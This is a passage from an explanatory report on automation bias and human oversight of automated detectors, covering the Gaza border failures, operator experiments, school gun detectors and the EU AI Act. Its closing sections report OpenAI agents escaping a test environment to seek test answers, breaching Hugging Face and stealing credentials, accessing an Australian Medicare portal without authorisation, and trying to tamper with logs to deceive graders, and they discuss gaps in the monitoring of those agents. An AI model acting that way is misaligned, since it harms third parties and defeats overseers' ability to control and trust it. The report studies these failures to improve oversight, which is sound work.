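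The other main failures were of command. Officers dismissed a plan they had, did not tell the chief of staff about it, withheld the night's intelligence from the troops at the fence, and did not carry out some of the chief of staff's orders. These failures did not require automation. Israel had made a similar mistake before the 1973 war, when, as Eiland recalls, its leaders mistook Egyptian and Syrian war preparations for an exercise. Reliance on technology is not among the six main causes that Turgeman's committee identified, although the committee's criticism of the army's organisational culture could include it.

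The reluctance to pass on bad news may have continued after the attack. In August 2026, the October Council, a group of bereaved families and survivors, cited soldiers, lookouts and security officials who said personnel were still afraid to raise warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*).

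## Measures against these errors and the evidence for them

Researchers have tried to stop operators relying too much on detectors through training, teamwork, accountability and new displays. They tested most of these measures in simulators, often on students, and seldom checked whether people watching cameras caught more events. Better training would not have helped the lookouts on the Gaza border, because they reported what they saw. The case for measures that deal directly with coverage gaps rests on reasoning rather than tests.

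| Measure | Omission errors | Commission errors | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining automation bias | No effect found | Fewer | Student experiment |
| Letting operators see the aid fail | Fewer, if practice includes missed events | Probably fewer, if practice includes wrong advice | Small student experiments |
| Adding a second operator | No effect found | No effect found | Student experiment |
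| Making operators accountable | Mixed results | Mixed results | Student and pilot experiments |
| Inserting test events | Should reduce them | Should reduce them if some tests are false alerts | Airport practice and laboratory searches |
| Searching again after every alert | Helps only where there was an alert | Should catch some before they do harm | Advice from an airport study |
| Prompting operators to look at neglected feeds | No gain in a camera simulation | Not designed for them | Laboratory tests and a small field trial |
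| Showing the information behind advice | Not tested | Fewer at the aid's first failure | Air traffic control experiment |
| Mapping, patrolling and testing coverage | Should reduce misses in gaps | No effect expected | Reasoning |

### Training

In a second experiment in her NASA report, Skitka gave 144 students the same flight simulation and an aid that again failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. Forty-eight students worked alone and the other 96 worked in pairs.

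Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group was also told that people tend to rely on such aids too much, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

| What students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 (64%) |
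| They must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check, and why people fail to | 2.59 (43%) |

Skitka reports that the explanation reduced commission errors, while the order to check and the "Verify" prompt did not. The explanation clearly did better than the ordinary instructions, but its advantage over the order to check is less certain. Judging by the spread of the scores, that advantage is only about 1.5 standard errors, and researchers usually look for a difference of about two.

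Neither the training nor the prompt significantly reduced omission errors, and the students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unreported events. A likely reason is that an unreported event doesn't remind people of their training the way a wrong instruction on the screen does, so they would have to keep checking the gauges throughout the session to notice it. The "Verify" prompt was even less likely to help, because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction.

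Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result fits that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The students took the test straight after training, so the benefit could be smaller for a guard who trained last year.

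Experiencing an aid's failures seems to reduce these errors where warnings do not. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), analysed the results of 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults. All of them were told that the aid could fail. For about half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter made sure those students knew.

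The aid then announced nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% also missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults during practice. This second group also checked more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the two groups missed it at similar rates (22% and 18%), presumably because the students who had only heard a warning had learned from the first miss.

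The practice did not reduce commission errors. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, in which wrong diagnoses during practice made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely between alarms. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed.

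A school that trained its guards only on false gun alerts might therefore make them better at questioning alerts but no better at noticing guns that the detector misses. It could also train them on recorded footage in which a gun appears but the detector gives no alert. However, the experiments were small and tested people within hours of practice. Training with too many failures could also make guards check a good detector more often than necessary, leaving less attention for feeds it does not cover.

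### A second operator

In their journal article on Skitka's second experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error. The students overlooked 31% of unreported events on average. If two people each overlooked that share and their errors were independent, the pair would miss only about 10%.

One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share a task. Skitka describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

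The second student in each pair, the "co-pilot", helped to monitor the instruments but also worked through up to 75 multiplication problems, while the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. This resembles a control room where a colleague writes reports and glances at the monitors. The result applies less clearly to a second guard who has nothing else to do, or who watches different feeds. A parallel simulation with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

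A school could try to keep the two judgements independent by having a second reviewer examine each flagged image without seeing the detector's box or the first reviewer's verdict. This might catch some commission errors, but the second reviewer would not see guns in images that the detector never flagged. If either reviewer can raise the alarm, the school will miss fewer guns but have more false alarms. Requiring both to agree will have the opposite effect.

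### Accountability

People who expect to have to justify a decision have a reason to look for more evidence before making it, but it is less clear whether an employer can create that expectation.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and varied how accountable the pilots were for their actions. This made no significant difference to performance. However, the researchers found afterwards that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same association in an experiment with students and another with pilots.

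Imposed accountability helped in some student experiments. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students accountable for different aspects of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors only among students who were not accountable.

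Pilots probably already felt responsible for their flights, so being held accountable by experimenters made little difference. Students in a laboratory have less at stake, so accountability can change their behavior more. Its effect also depends on what people are accountable for. Having to defend the accuracy of each decision gives students a reason to check the gauges that a general wish to do well may not.

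The association among the pilots does not establish that feeling accountable caused them to check. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check, and some pilots may have described themselves as accountable because they remembered checking. Their memories were also not always reliable, since they tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there when they explained their decisions.

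Holding guards accountable for only one kind of error could do harm. A guard who must explain every needless lockdown but never a dismissed alert has a reason to dismiss unclear images, while a guard asked only about missed guns has a reason to report every object that resembles one, such as an umbrella. Asking guards to explain how they checked, whatever the outcome, would avoid both incentives, though these experiments did not test this on camera operators. Employers also cannot ask about missed guns that nobody discovered.

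### Inserted test events

Airports address this problem by adding known threats to ordinary screening. Threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005) that a message appears if the screener does not find the artificial threat in time. Screeners also get a message when they find an artificial threat, and when they report a threat in a bag that had no artificial one.

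The technique should help by telling screeners about misses that would otherwise stay hidden. Together with covert tests, it also raises the share of bags that contain a threat to about 2% to 4%, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much adding test images could matter. Suppose an operator has a d′ of 2 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. If one image in 1,000 shows a gun, the criterion that minimises errors catches fewer than 1% of the guns. If test images raise the share to 3%, the best criterion catches about 23% and wrongly flags about 0.3% of harmless images. Real operators will not follow the formula exactly, but it shows why a few artificial threats could change how they respond to real ones.

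Airports also use the results to measure performance, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note, but this use does not show whether the technique makes screeners better at finding real threats. Maguire and Dunn wrote a plan for the US Federal Aviation Administration to test whether the technique improved and maintained bomb detection by screeners who had to judge an automated detector's alarms. Their task resembles that of people who review a gun detector's alerts, but the plan contains no results.

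Adding test images would be easiest in alert-only review. The company could put pictures of real guns and of harmless objects into the queue and see which ones its staff confirmed. This would measure how well staff judge alerts, and any harmless objects they confirmed would be commission errors.

Fake threats are harder to insert into live video because an artificial person with a gun would have to move naturally, pass behind pillars and appear on the next camera a few seconds later, or guards would learn to spot the fake. The software would also have to add the figure after the detector had examined the feed. Otherwise the detector might flag it, and the test would measure only how guards respond to alerts. A test of omission errors must show guards the gun without an alert, both on cameras connected to the detector and on cameras that are not, and must include a comparison group that works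 without the detector.

The test would have to end before anyone called the police. A message could appear as soon as the guard reported the gun, but the guard might miss it, as the principal at Kenwood High School missed the text that cancelled an alert. The system should therefore block the outgoing call during a test but still let through a report of a real gun that appeared at the same moment. Because it is hard to guarantee both, the safest version may be to show recorded footage on a separate training screen, although guards would then know they were being tested.

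Donald's paper on operator vigilance covers a simpler method, inserting graphic objects into the picture. An object that looks nothing like a threat could show whether a guard was looking at a feed, but not whether the guard would recognise a gun there. Inserting only images of guns would not be enough either, because people can miss a rare kind of target even when another kind is common.

Measuring one guard's hit rate reliably takes many tests. A guard who catches 16 of 20 artificial guns has a hit rate of 80%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using aggregated data to assess individuals. For a small school, it may make more sense to combine all the guards' results and check on which cameras or in which situations they miss the most guns.

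### Sending every alert to a second search

In the airport experiment, screeners who judged the detector's frames missed more knives when a frame was in the wrong place. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with a frame to a second search instead of having screeners judge the frame. The first screener would still examine the images for guns, knives and any bombs the detector had missed.

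Under this rule, a screener who correctly judged a framed laptop harmless could no longer clear the bag with a knife in the side pocket. But the second search has to cover the whole bag to find the knife. Staff may open the bag or test it for traces of explosives, and the trace test would miss a knife.

The rule does little for omission errors. If a detector puts false frames on 7% of bags, about 7% of knives will get a second search by chance, and the rest will still depend on the first screener. The rule also takes time, because current detectors of the kind in the experiment raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of harmless bags, and each of those bags would need a search. Some countries let screeners dismiss alarms on screen to avoid the delay. Huegli and colleagues expect newer scanners to bring the rate to 5% or less, which they think airports could handle without extra staff. Their experiment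 did not test the rule.

At a school, the equivalent would be to check the whole image and the neighbouring cameras after every alert, even when the marked object is plainly an umbrella. This takes a minute or two and might reveal a real gun at the edge of the image.

### Prompts based on where operators look

Software can also track operators' eye movements and point out feeds they have neglected. Marois and colleagues tested a headset called Scantracker, which flashes yellow marks around a camera feed that the operator has not looked at for some time. It also warns operators who stare at one feed for too long, and suggests a short break when their eye movements indicate fading attention.

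Highlighting the displays that an operator has neglected is meant to reduce omission errors, and the best evidence for it comes from search and rescue rather than surveillance. Taylor and others built a system called EyeFrame for people supervising between four and ten semi-autonomous search-and-rescue agents, each on its own map. It put red frames around the most neglected maps, and people rescued more targets with it, particularly when they supervised more than six agents. In a simulation of urban camera surveillance, Scantracker changed how people scanned the screens, but they did not detect more incidents.

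Marois and colleagues tested Scantracker in the operations centre of Quebec City's airport, where staff monitor 60 cameras on a video wall while doing paperwork. Ten operators completed 25 sessions of about an hour. Four wore the headset and six worked as usual, depending on their shifts.

Workload was similar in both groups. On a ten-point scale, operators rated the warnings about neglected cameras 4.0 for usefulness on average, the warnings about fading attention 3.6, and the warnings about staring 2.3. These ratings varied too much to differ reliably from the middle of the scale. Operators rated their own performance 6.2 with the headset and 9.4 without it, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. For security reasons, the researchers could not intervene in the surveillance work, and they did not measure whether anyone detected more incidents.

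One operator said the prompts were a useful reminder to look up from other tasks, but another said they concentrated less on paperwork because of "constantly waiting for other notifications". Operators who wait for notifications this way might come to rely on them and look at a camera only when the headset prompts them.

Treating every neglected feed alike could also misdirect a guard's attention. At the invented school, it would draw the guard's attention from the indoor feeds to outdoor ones that the detector already covers. Marois and colleagues suggest programming extra prompts for high-priority cameras, and a school could give the highest priority to cameras without a detector.

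### Displays of the evidence and of the detector's limits

A display can make wrong advice easier to recognise by showing the information behind it. Wickens describes an experiment by Trapsilawati in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The radar showed the aircraft from above and gave little sense of their relative heights. After a period of perfect advice, the aid recommended a change of course that would have brought one aircraft too close to a third.

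Half the participants also had a display that showed the traffic from the side. Their performance fell much less than the others' when the aid first failed, and it was slightly better when the aid was right. Such a display can therefore reduce commission errors without losing the benefits of automation.

Participants with the side view had information that the others lacked, so the experiment does not show that explaining the aid's reasoning would have helped as much. A guard who opens the live feed after an alert already has the equivalent of the side view, but may still look at a clarinet without recognizing it, just as some of Manzey and colleagues' students looked at their readings without registering them.

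The harm from an automation error also depends on how much of the work the automation does. In another experiment that Wickens describes, people moved a simulated robotic arm unaided, with a guide line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The autopilot performed best until it received the wrong coordinates, and then it did the most harm. The guide line helped somewhat and did little harm when it was wrong. By analogy, a guard has a better chance of recovering from a gun detector's error if the detector marks feeds but leaves them all visible than if it keeps the screens blank until it finds a gun. This is an inference from robotics, however, and Wickens notes that the air traffic experiment did not test what happens when this less powerful kind of automation fails.

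Neither experiment used a display that showed what the automation could not do. A school could put a coloured border around each feed that the detector is analysing, with the time of the last successful check. Guards would then be less likely to assume that no alert from an unconnected camera means the area is safe. They might also look less at the connected feeds, which would be sensible only if the detector catches most guns there.

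### Finding and closing coverage gaps

None of the measures for operators extends a detector's coverage. A site has to find out where the gaps are before it can connect more cameras or send people to watch those places. A coverage map records who or what would report each kind of event in each place and at each time. For the invented school, part of it would look like this:

| Place | Visible gun, guard on duty | Visible gun, guard off duty | Gun hidden in a bag |
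|---|---|---|---|
| Car park and sports fields | Detector | Detector | Nothing |
| Corridors, stairwells and cafeteria | Guard, if looking | Nothing | Nothing |
| Restrooms | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The map corrects the mistaken belief that the system monitors the places left empty on the map. That belief is what turns a limit of the system into a coverage gap. The school can then decide which of those places to cover and tell staff about the rest. The school has to update the map whenever it moves a camera or changes the software's settings, because an outdated map could also give false reassurance.

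Outage alarms address unintended gaps in coverage. A good check would feed the software a short recording of a gun at regular intervals and raise an alarm if it failed to respond. This is better than checking that the computer is switched on, because a running computer may have stopped analysing video. If crashes happen at random times, a daily check leaves a crash unnoticed for 12 hours on average and an hourly check for 30 minutes. The recording tests the software but not the camera, which could be dirty or pointing at a wall. A lost feed should also be treated as a possible attack, since Hamas began its assault by shooting at cameras.

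Patrols can cover places where the detector cannot work. In the earlier example, 400 of the 460 unreported intrusions happened in the gap. A patrol that finds half the intrusions in the area it walks would find 200 there, compared with 30 in the covered area. The advantage would shrink if intruders learned the route, so the patrol should vary its times and sometimes visit the covered area.

Planned tests show whether the map is right. Finding a gap takes far fewer tests than measuring a hit rate. If a detector catches 90% of guns in a certain place, it has only a one in 1,000 chance of missing three independent tests in a row, so three misses in a row are strong evidence of a gap or a fault. To show with 95% confidence that the hit rate there is at least 90%, the school would need 29 detections in a row.

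The tests should therefore cover many places a few times each, including distant corners and cameras that staff only assume are connected. At Antioch High School, a walk around the cafeteria with a replica gun could have shown that the detector gave no alert where the student later fired, whether because of the camera's direction or its distance. Such a test should take place in an empty building, with the police informed in advance.

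The evidence for these measures is indirect. It comes from calculations of coverage and from cases in which people discovered a gap too late, not from trials that compare sites with and without maps, patrols or tests. In a simple first trial, researchers could give school staff a blank floor plan and ask them to mark where the detector would report a gun. They could then give a coverage map to half the schools in a district and repeat the exercise months later to see whether staff at those schools had a better idea of which areas they needed to watch themselves.

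## Human oversight of automated monitors in law and practice

Lawmakers often respond to errors in automated systems by requiring a person to oversee the systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is one such rule, and it explicitly mentions automation bias. It gives overseers several ways to deal with a wrong alert, but only one of its duties clearly helps with an event the system never reports.

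### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in biometrics, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider, the company that supplies the system, can build in oversight measures, specify measures for the organisation using the system to implement, or do both.

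The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", and adds a requirement for certain biometric systems. Based on the experimental evidence, these duties do more to address wrong alerts than missing ones.

| Duty | Wrong alerts | Missing alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Helps | Helps if overseers learn what the system cannot report |
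| Remain aware of automation bias | Probably helps | No effect found |
| Interpret the output correctly | Helps | Helps only if overseers also learn what silence means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Helps | Nothing to override |
| Interrupt the system, for example with a stop button | Helps if the system acts on its own errors | Does not recover the missed event |
| Have two people confirm a biometric identification | Should help | No effect on people the system fails to identify |

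The duty to understand the system's limits could close a coverage gap. At the hypothetical school, the guard would have to know that the indoor cameras have no detector. The provider can explain that its software does not find hidden guns, but it may not know about the indoor cameras, because only the school knows which cameras it has connected and where they point. The duty to watch for anomalies helps less, because a detector that misses a gun looks the same as one with no gun to detect.

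The Act's duty concerning automation bias is weaker than it sounds. The Act describes the bias as relying too much on a system's output, and it is not obvious that the absence of an alert counts as output. The provider also only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, and awareness doesn't reliably change what people do. In Skitka's study, students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation bias, but they did not miss significantly fewer events that the system failed to report.

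An override power would have helped Emil, the guard who called the police about a clarinet, only if he had recognised that the alert was wrong. People can also override a system too readily. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes reject its advice even though it performs better than they do.

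### Confirmation by two people

The biometric rule covers systems that identify people remotely, such as software that matches faces on a camera feed against a list of wanted people. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose each checker accepts 95% of correct matches and 20% of wrong ones. If they err independently, both will accept 0.95² ≈ 90% of the correct matches and 0.2² = 4% of the wrong ones. Requiring both to accept therefore prevents four-fifths of the wrongful actions that a single checker would allow, but also rejects about five more correct matches in every 100. The benefit will be smaller if the same resemblance misleads both checkers.

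The pairs in Skitka's experiment made as many errors as students working alone, but the members of each pair shared one task and did not verify anything separately. The result is therefore a reason to keep the two checks independent, not evidence against the rule.

The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat a second check as disproportionate. In these settings, a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

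### When the duties will apply

No organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems before they took effect. The reasons given in its preamble are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess the systems.

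The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products already subject to EU safety law. FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain systems used by public authorities.

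The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Article 14. But the Omnibus relaxed a more general duty that could affect oversight. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. Practitioners quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* say that oversight depends on the overseer having enough AI literacy, training and authority to notice when something is wrong.

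In 2026, the Commission also produced separate draft guidelines on the Act's high-risk classification and transparency rules, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The classification matters for camera surveillance because software that detects guns without identifying anyone may not count as high-risk. A school might then have no duty under Article 14 to oversee its gun detector, although it would have the same practical reasons to do so.

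### What human review can do

The case for human review is strongest where a detector raises many false alerts. Without reviewers in Baltimore County, for example, police would have had to answer thousands of needless gun alerts. Even at Kenwood High School, the reviewers cancelled the alert promptly, and the harm came from what happened afterwards. Reviewers may also have information the software lacks, such as that the drama club is rehearsing with a prop rifle.

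Review can also establish who is responsible for a decision. If an analyst has to confirm an alert before anyone calls the police, a student handcuffed by mistake can ask who confirmed it and why. Responsibility is harder to establish when software contacts the police directly and the vendor, the school and the police can blame one another.

A rule can assign responsibility for an error to the person with the least power to prevent it. Jovchevski and colleagues associate automation bias with negligence when operators failed to check contradictory evidence that they could easily have checked, unless their workload was unreasonable. They discuss reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. If the analysts did not have time to verify the targets, they argue, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system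 and not to automation bias.

Their definition also changes how to judge a reviewer whose screen stays blank until the detector flags something. When the detector misses a gun, this reviewer has no contradictory evidence to consult. Any fault lies with whoever decided that nobody would watch the feeds or who let the school believe that the reviewer was watching them.

A brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, takes a similarly broad view of responsibility. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace the problem to users, technical design and organisations, and make a recommendation about each:

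- Users should have to meet standards for understanding a system, and vendors should communicate its limits clearly.
- Designers should keep interfaces consistent, take human behaviour into account, and explain any departures to existing users.
- Organisations should review their policies regularly and update them as the technology changes.

Their case study of Tesla's driver-assistance software shows why a warning may not be enough. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. After a long federal investigation, Tesla recalled two million vehicles in 2023 and made the alerts more prominent. It added no training or certification, and drivers could skip the written summary of the update. Regulators opened a new investigation in April 2024. Driving differs from monitoring cameras,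 but some Tesla drivers did not watch the road despite repeated warnings.

Kahn and colleagues find that the US Army favoured the system's judgement in managing Patriot, whereas the Navy favoured the human's in managing its Aegis combat system. They also describe harm from bias against the automation in the Aegis case, so teaching operators to distrust a system is not a general solution. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent all errors, but well-calibrated human and technical safeguards together offer the best chance of reducing them.

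All three recommendations could help with missing alerts if organisations applied them to coverage gaps. A test of users' understanding could cover which cameras the detector analyses, and a policy review could include a new coverage map. But a vendor could meet the first recommendation with a course on how to judge alerts, which would leave the coverage gaps unchanged.

### What reviewers never see

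Human reviewers see only what the detector flags, so human review gives false assurance when people think it covers everything the detector examines. A parent who hears that trained staff check the system around the clock may assume that they will catch guns the detector misses.

A formal definition of oversight makes the difference clear. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, describe it as a rule that takes the input, the machine's prediction and the person's own expertise, and returns one of two answers:

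oversight(input, prediction, expertise) → accept or reject.

In one example, a moderator receives a message from an online forum along with the software's prediction of whether it is hate speech. The moderator could also reject a prediction that the message is harmless. But the forum uses software because it has too many messages for people to read. If only the flagged messages reach the moderator, the moderator can correct false alarms but can't catch hate speech that the software wrongly labeled harmless.

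An organisation can find some of the software's misses by having people review a random sample of what it did not flag. This works better for common errors than for rare ones. If one unflagged item in 100 is a miss, a reviewer who reads 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one in 10,000 is a miss, the reviewer would have to read about 30,000 for the same chance. The organisation is therefore better off spending part of its effort on planned tests, where it knows there is something to find.

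Relieving reviewers of other work may not prevent automation bias either. An earlier experiment found complacency only in people who had several tasks. But Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that also found automation bias in people with a single task, such as interpreting heart traces or looking for cancer in scans.

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend adding friction to a system's design so that operators stop and reflect before they accept its advice. The system can easily prompt this reflection when it raises an alert. When the detector misses a gun, the operator gets no prompt unless the system also interrupts at other times, which would take attention away from the feeds.

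### Software that monitors AI agents

AI companies face a similar problem with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks. These companies run too many agents for people to read everything the agents do, so monitoring software examines the activity and people review what it flags. Some monitors also read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before acting.

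In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, describes several signals that people received before they understood what was happening.

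| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of the message board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop |
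| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after an internal service failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

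The intrusion into Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July and was detected by the company's own defences. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected its own agents to it only on 20 July, with help from its monitors.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed and failed to act on several warnings, which are different failures. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, the detector worked and staff correctly traced the alert to its source, but they judged that the run could continue. This was possibly because agents in ExploitGym are told to attack software, so activity that would be alarming elsewhere could look like part of the test.

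The monitoring also had a coverage gap. OpenAI says it had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on agents that write code for its staff, rather than on research work such as these tests. The security tools could detect unusual traffic or account activity but were not designed to recognise from the agents' reasoning that they were looking for a way to cheat.

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened. An earlier alert also might not have stopped the agents, since the alert on 27 June did not.

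### OpenAI's changes to its monitoring

OpenAI now aims to extend chain-of-thought monitoring to every workload in which a model has access to tools. That would close the gap between coding and research, but the monitors could still miss events within the workloads they cover. They look for signs of several kinds of misconduct, including deception, data theft and sabotage. Shin's experiments on narrow instructions suggest that a model may leave out a danger that its instructions do not mention, and OpenAI observes that agents can misbehave in new ways that do not fit its existing categories.

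OpenAI now also expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In signal detection terms, the company has made its criterion for stopping an agent laxer, because an unclear alert can lead to a pause even if nobody is convinced of danger. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert, so that an inattentive operator would no longer leave the agents running.

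These changes deal with both wrong judgements and missing alerts. OpenAI also plans to regularly test its controls with automated probes, much as a school might walk a replica gun past its cameras. None of this shows yet how many dangerous runs the new monitors miss, or how many harmless ones staff pause.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

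Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that it discovered the activity in mid-August, while reviewing its earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face incident. The company emailed the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI notified the Australians 84 days after the access. It took roughly 58 days to discover what its agent had done, then investigated for 26 days without telling them. It emailed the notice to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, informed Australia's cyber security agency on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. As at Kenwood, information took too long to reach the people who could act on it.

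The Australian government did not detect the access either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an investigation would examine why. Neither organisation recognised the breach for nearly two months, so the lack of a report from either one was not evidence that no breach had occurred. If OpenAI's monitoring of research work was as limited in June as its August report indicates, OpenAI probably missed the breach because of a coverage gap. But a monitor could also have covered the run and missed the access, or raised an alert that nobody followed up.

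### How agents differ from people on camera

A company that monitors only its coding agents is in much the same position as a school that connects only its outdoor cameras. Its reviewers have the same reasons to misread a lack of alerts and to expect the next alert to be harmless.

Unlike activity in a school, an agent's work leaves a detailed record. OpenAI has reviewed millions of past runs with newer methods, and it found the Medicare access through this kind of review. A school can also search its old footage, but the footage will not show a gun that was never in view. An agent's chain of thought may also reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, whereas a camera usually cannot detect a weapon until someone takes it out. Such records are useful only if they are complete and accurate. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or logs to deceive automated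 graders, although it says that none of the observed attempts to alter records of tool use affected the logs its monitors see.

Stopping an agent is also much easier and safer than confronting a student. A mistaken pause only wastes time and computing power, so if missing a real threat would be similarly harmful in both cases, pausing an agent should require less evidence than calling armed police.

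Agents can act faster than people can review them. On 11 July, agents obtained secret credentials from Hugging Face and shared them with other agents within half an hour. OpenAI's targets allow up to 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 for them to decide whether an alert is false. An alert raised at the moment of the theft could have come too late to prevent the sharing, so the monitor would have to flag an earlier step or stop the agents itself.

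Reviewing an agent's work may also be harder than reviewing a picture, because judging a long series of technical actions may require as much skill as carrying them out. This is closer to the impossible task Bainbridge described. A summary written by another AI model would save time, but the reviewer would depend on what the summary included.

In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's staff received alerts and investigated them. Their main errors were in deciding what the alerts meant and whom to tell, so the incidents do not show that the monitors made staff less watchful. To test for automation bias, a company could plant misconduct in recorded runs, leave some of it unflagged, and compare reviewers with and without a monitor.
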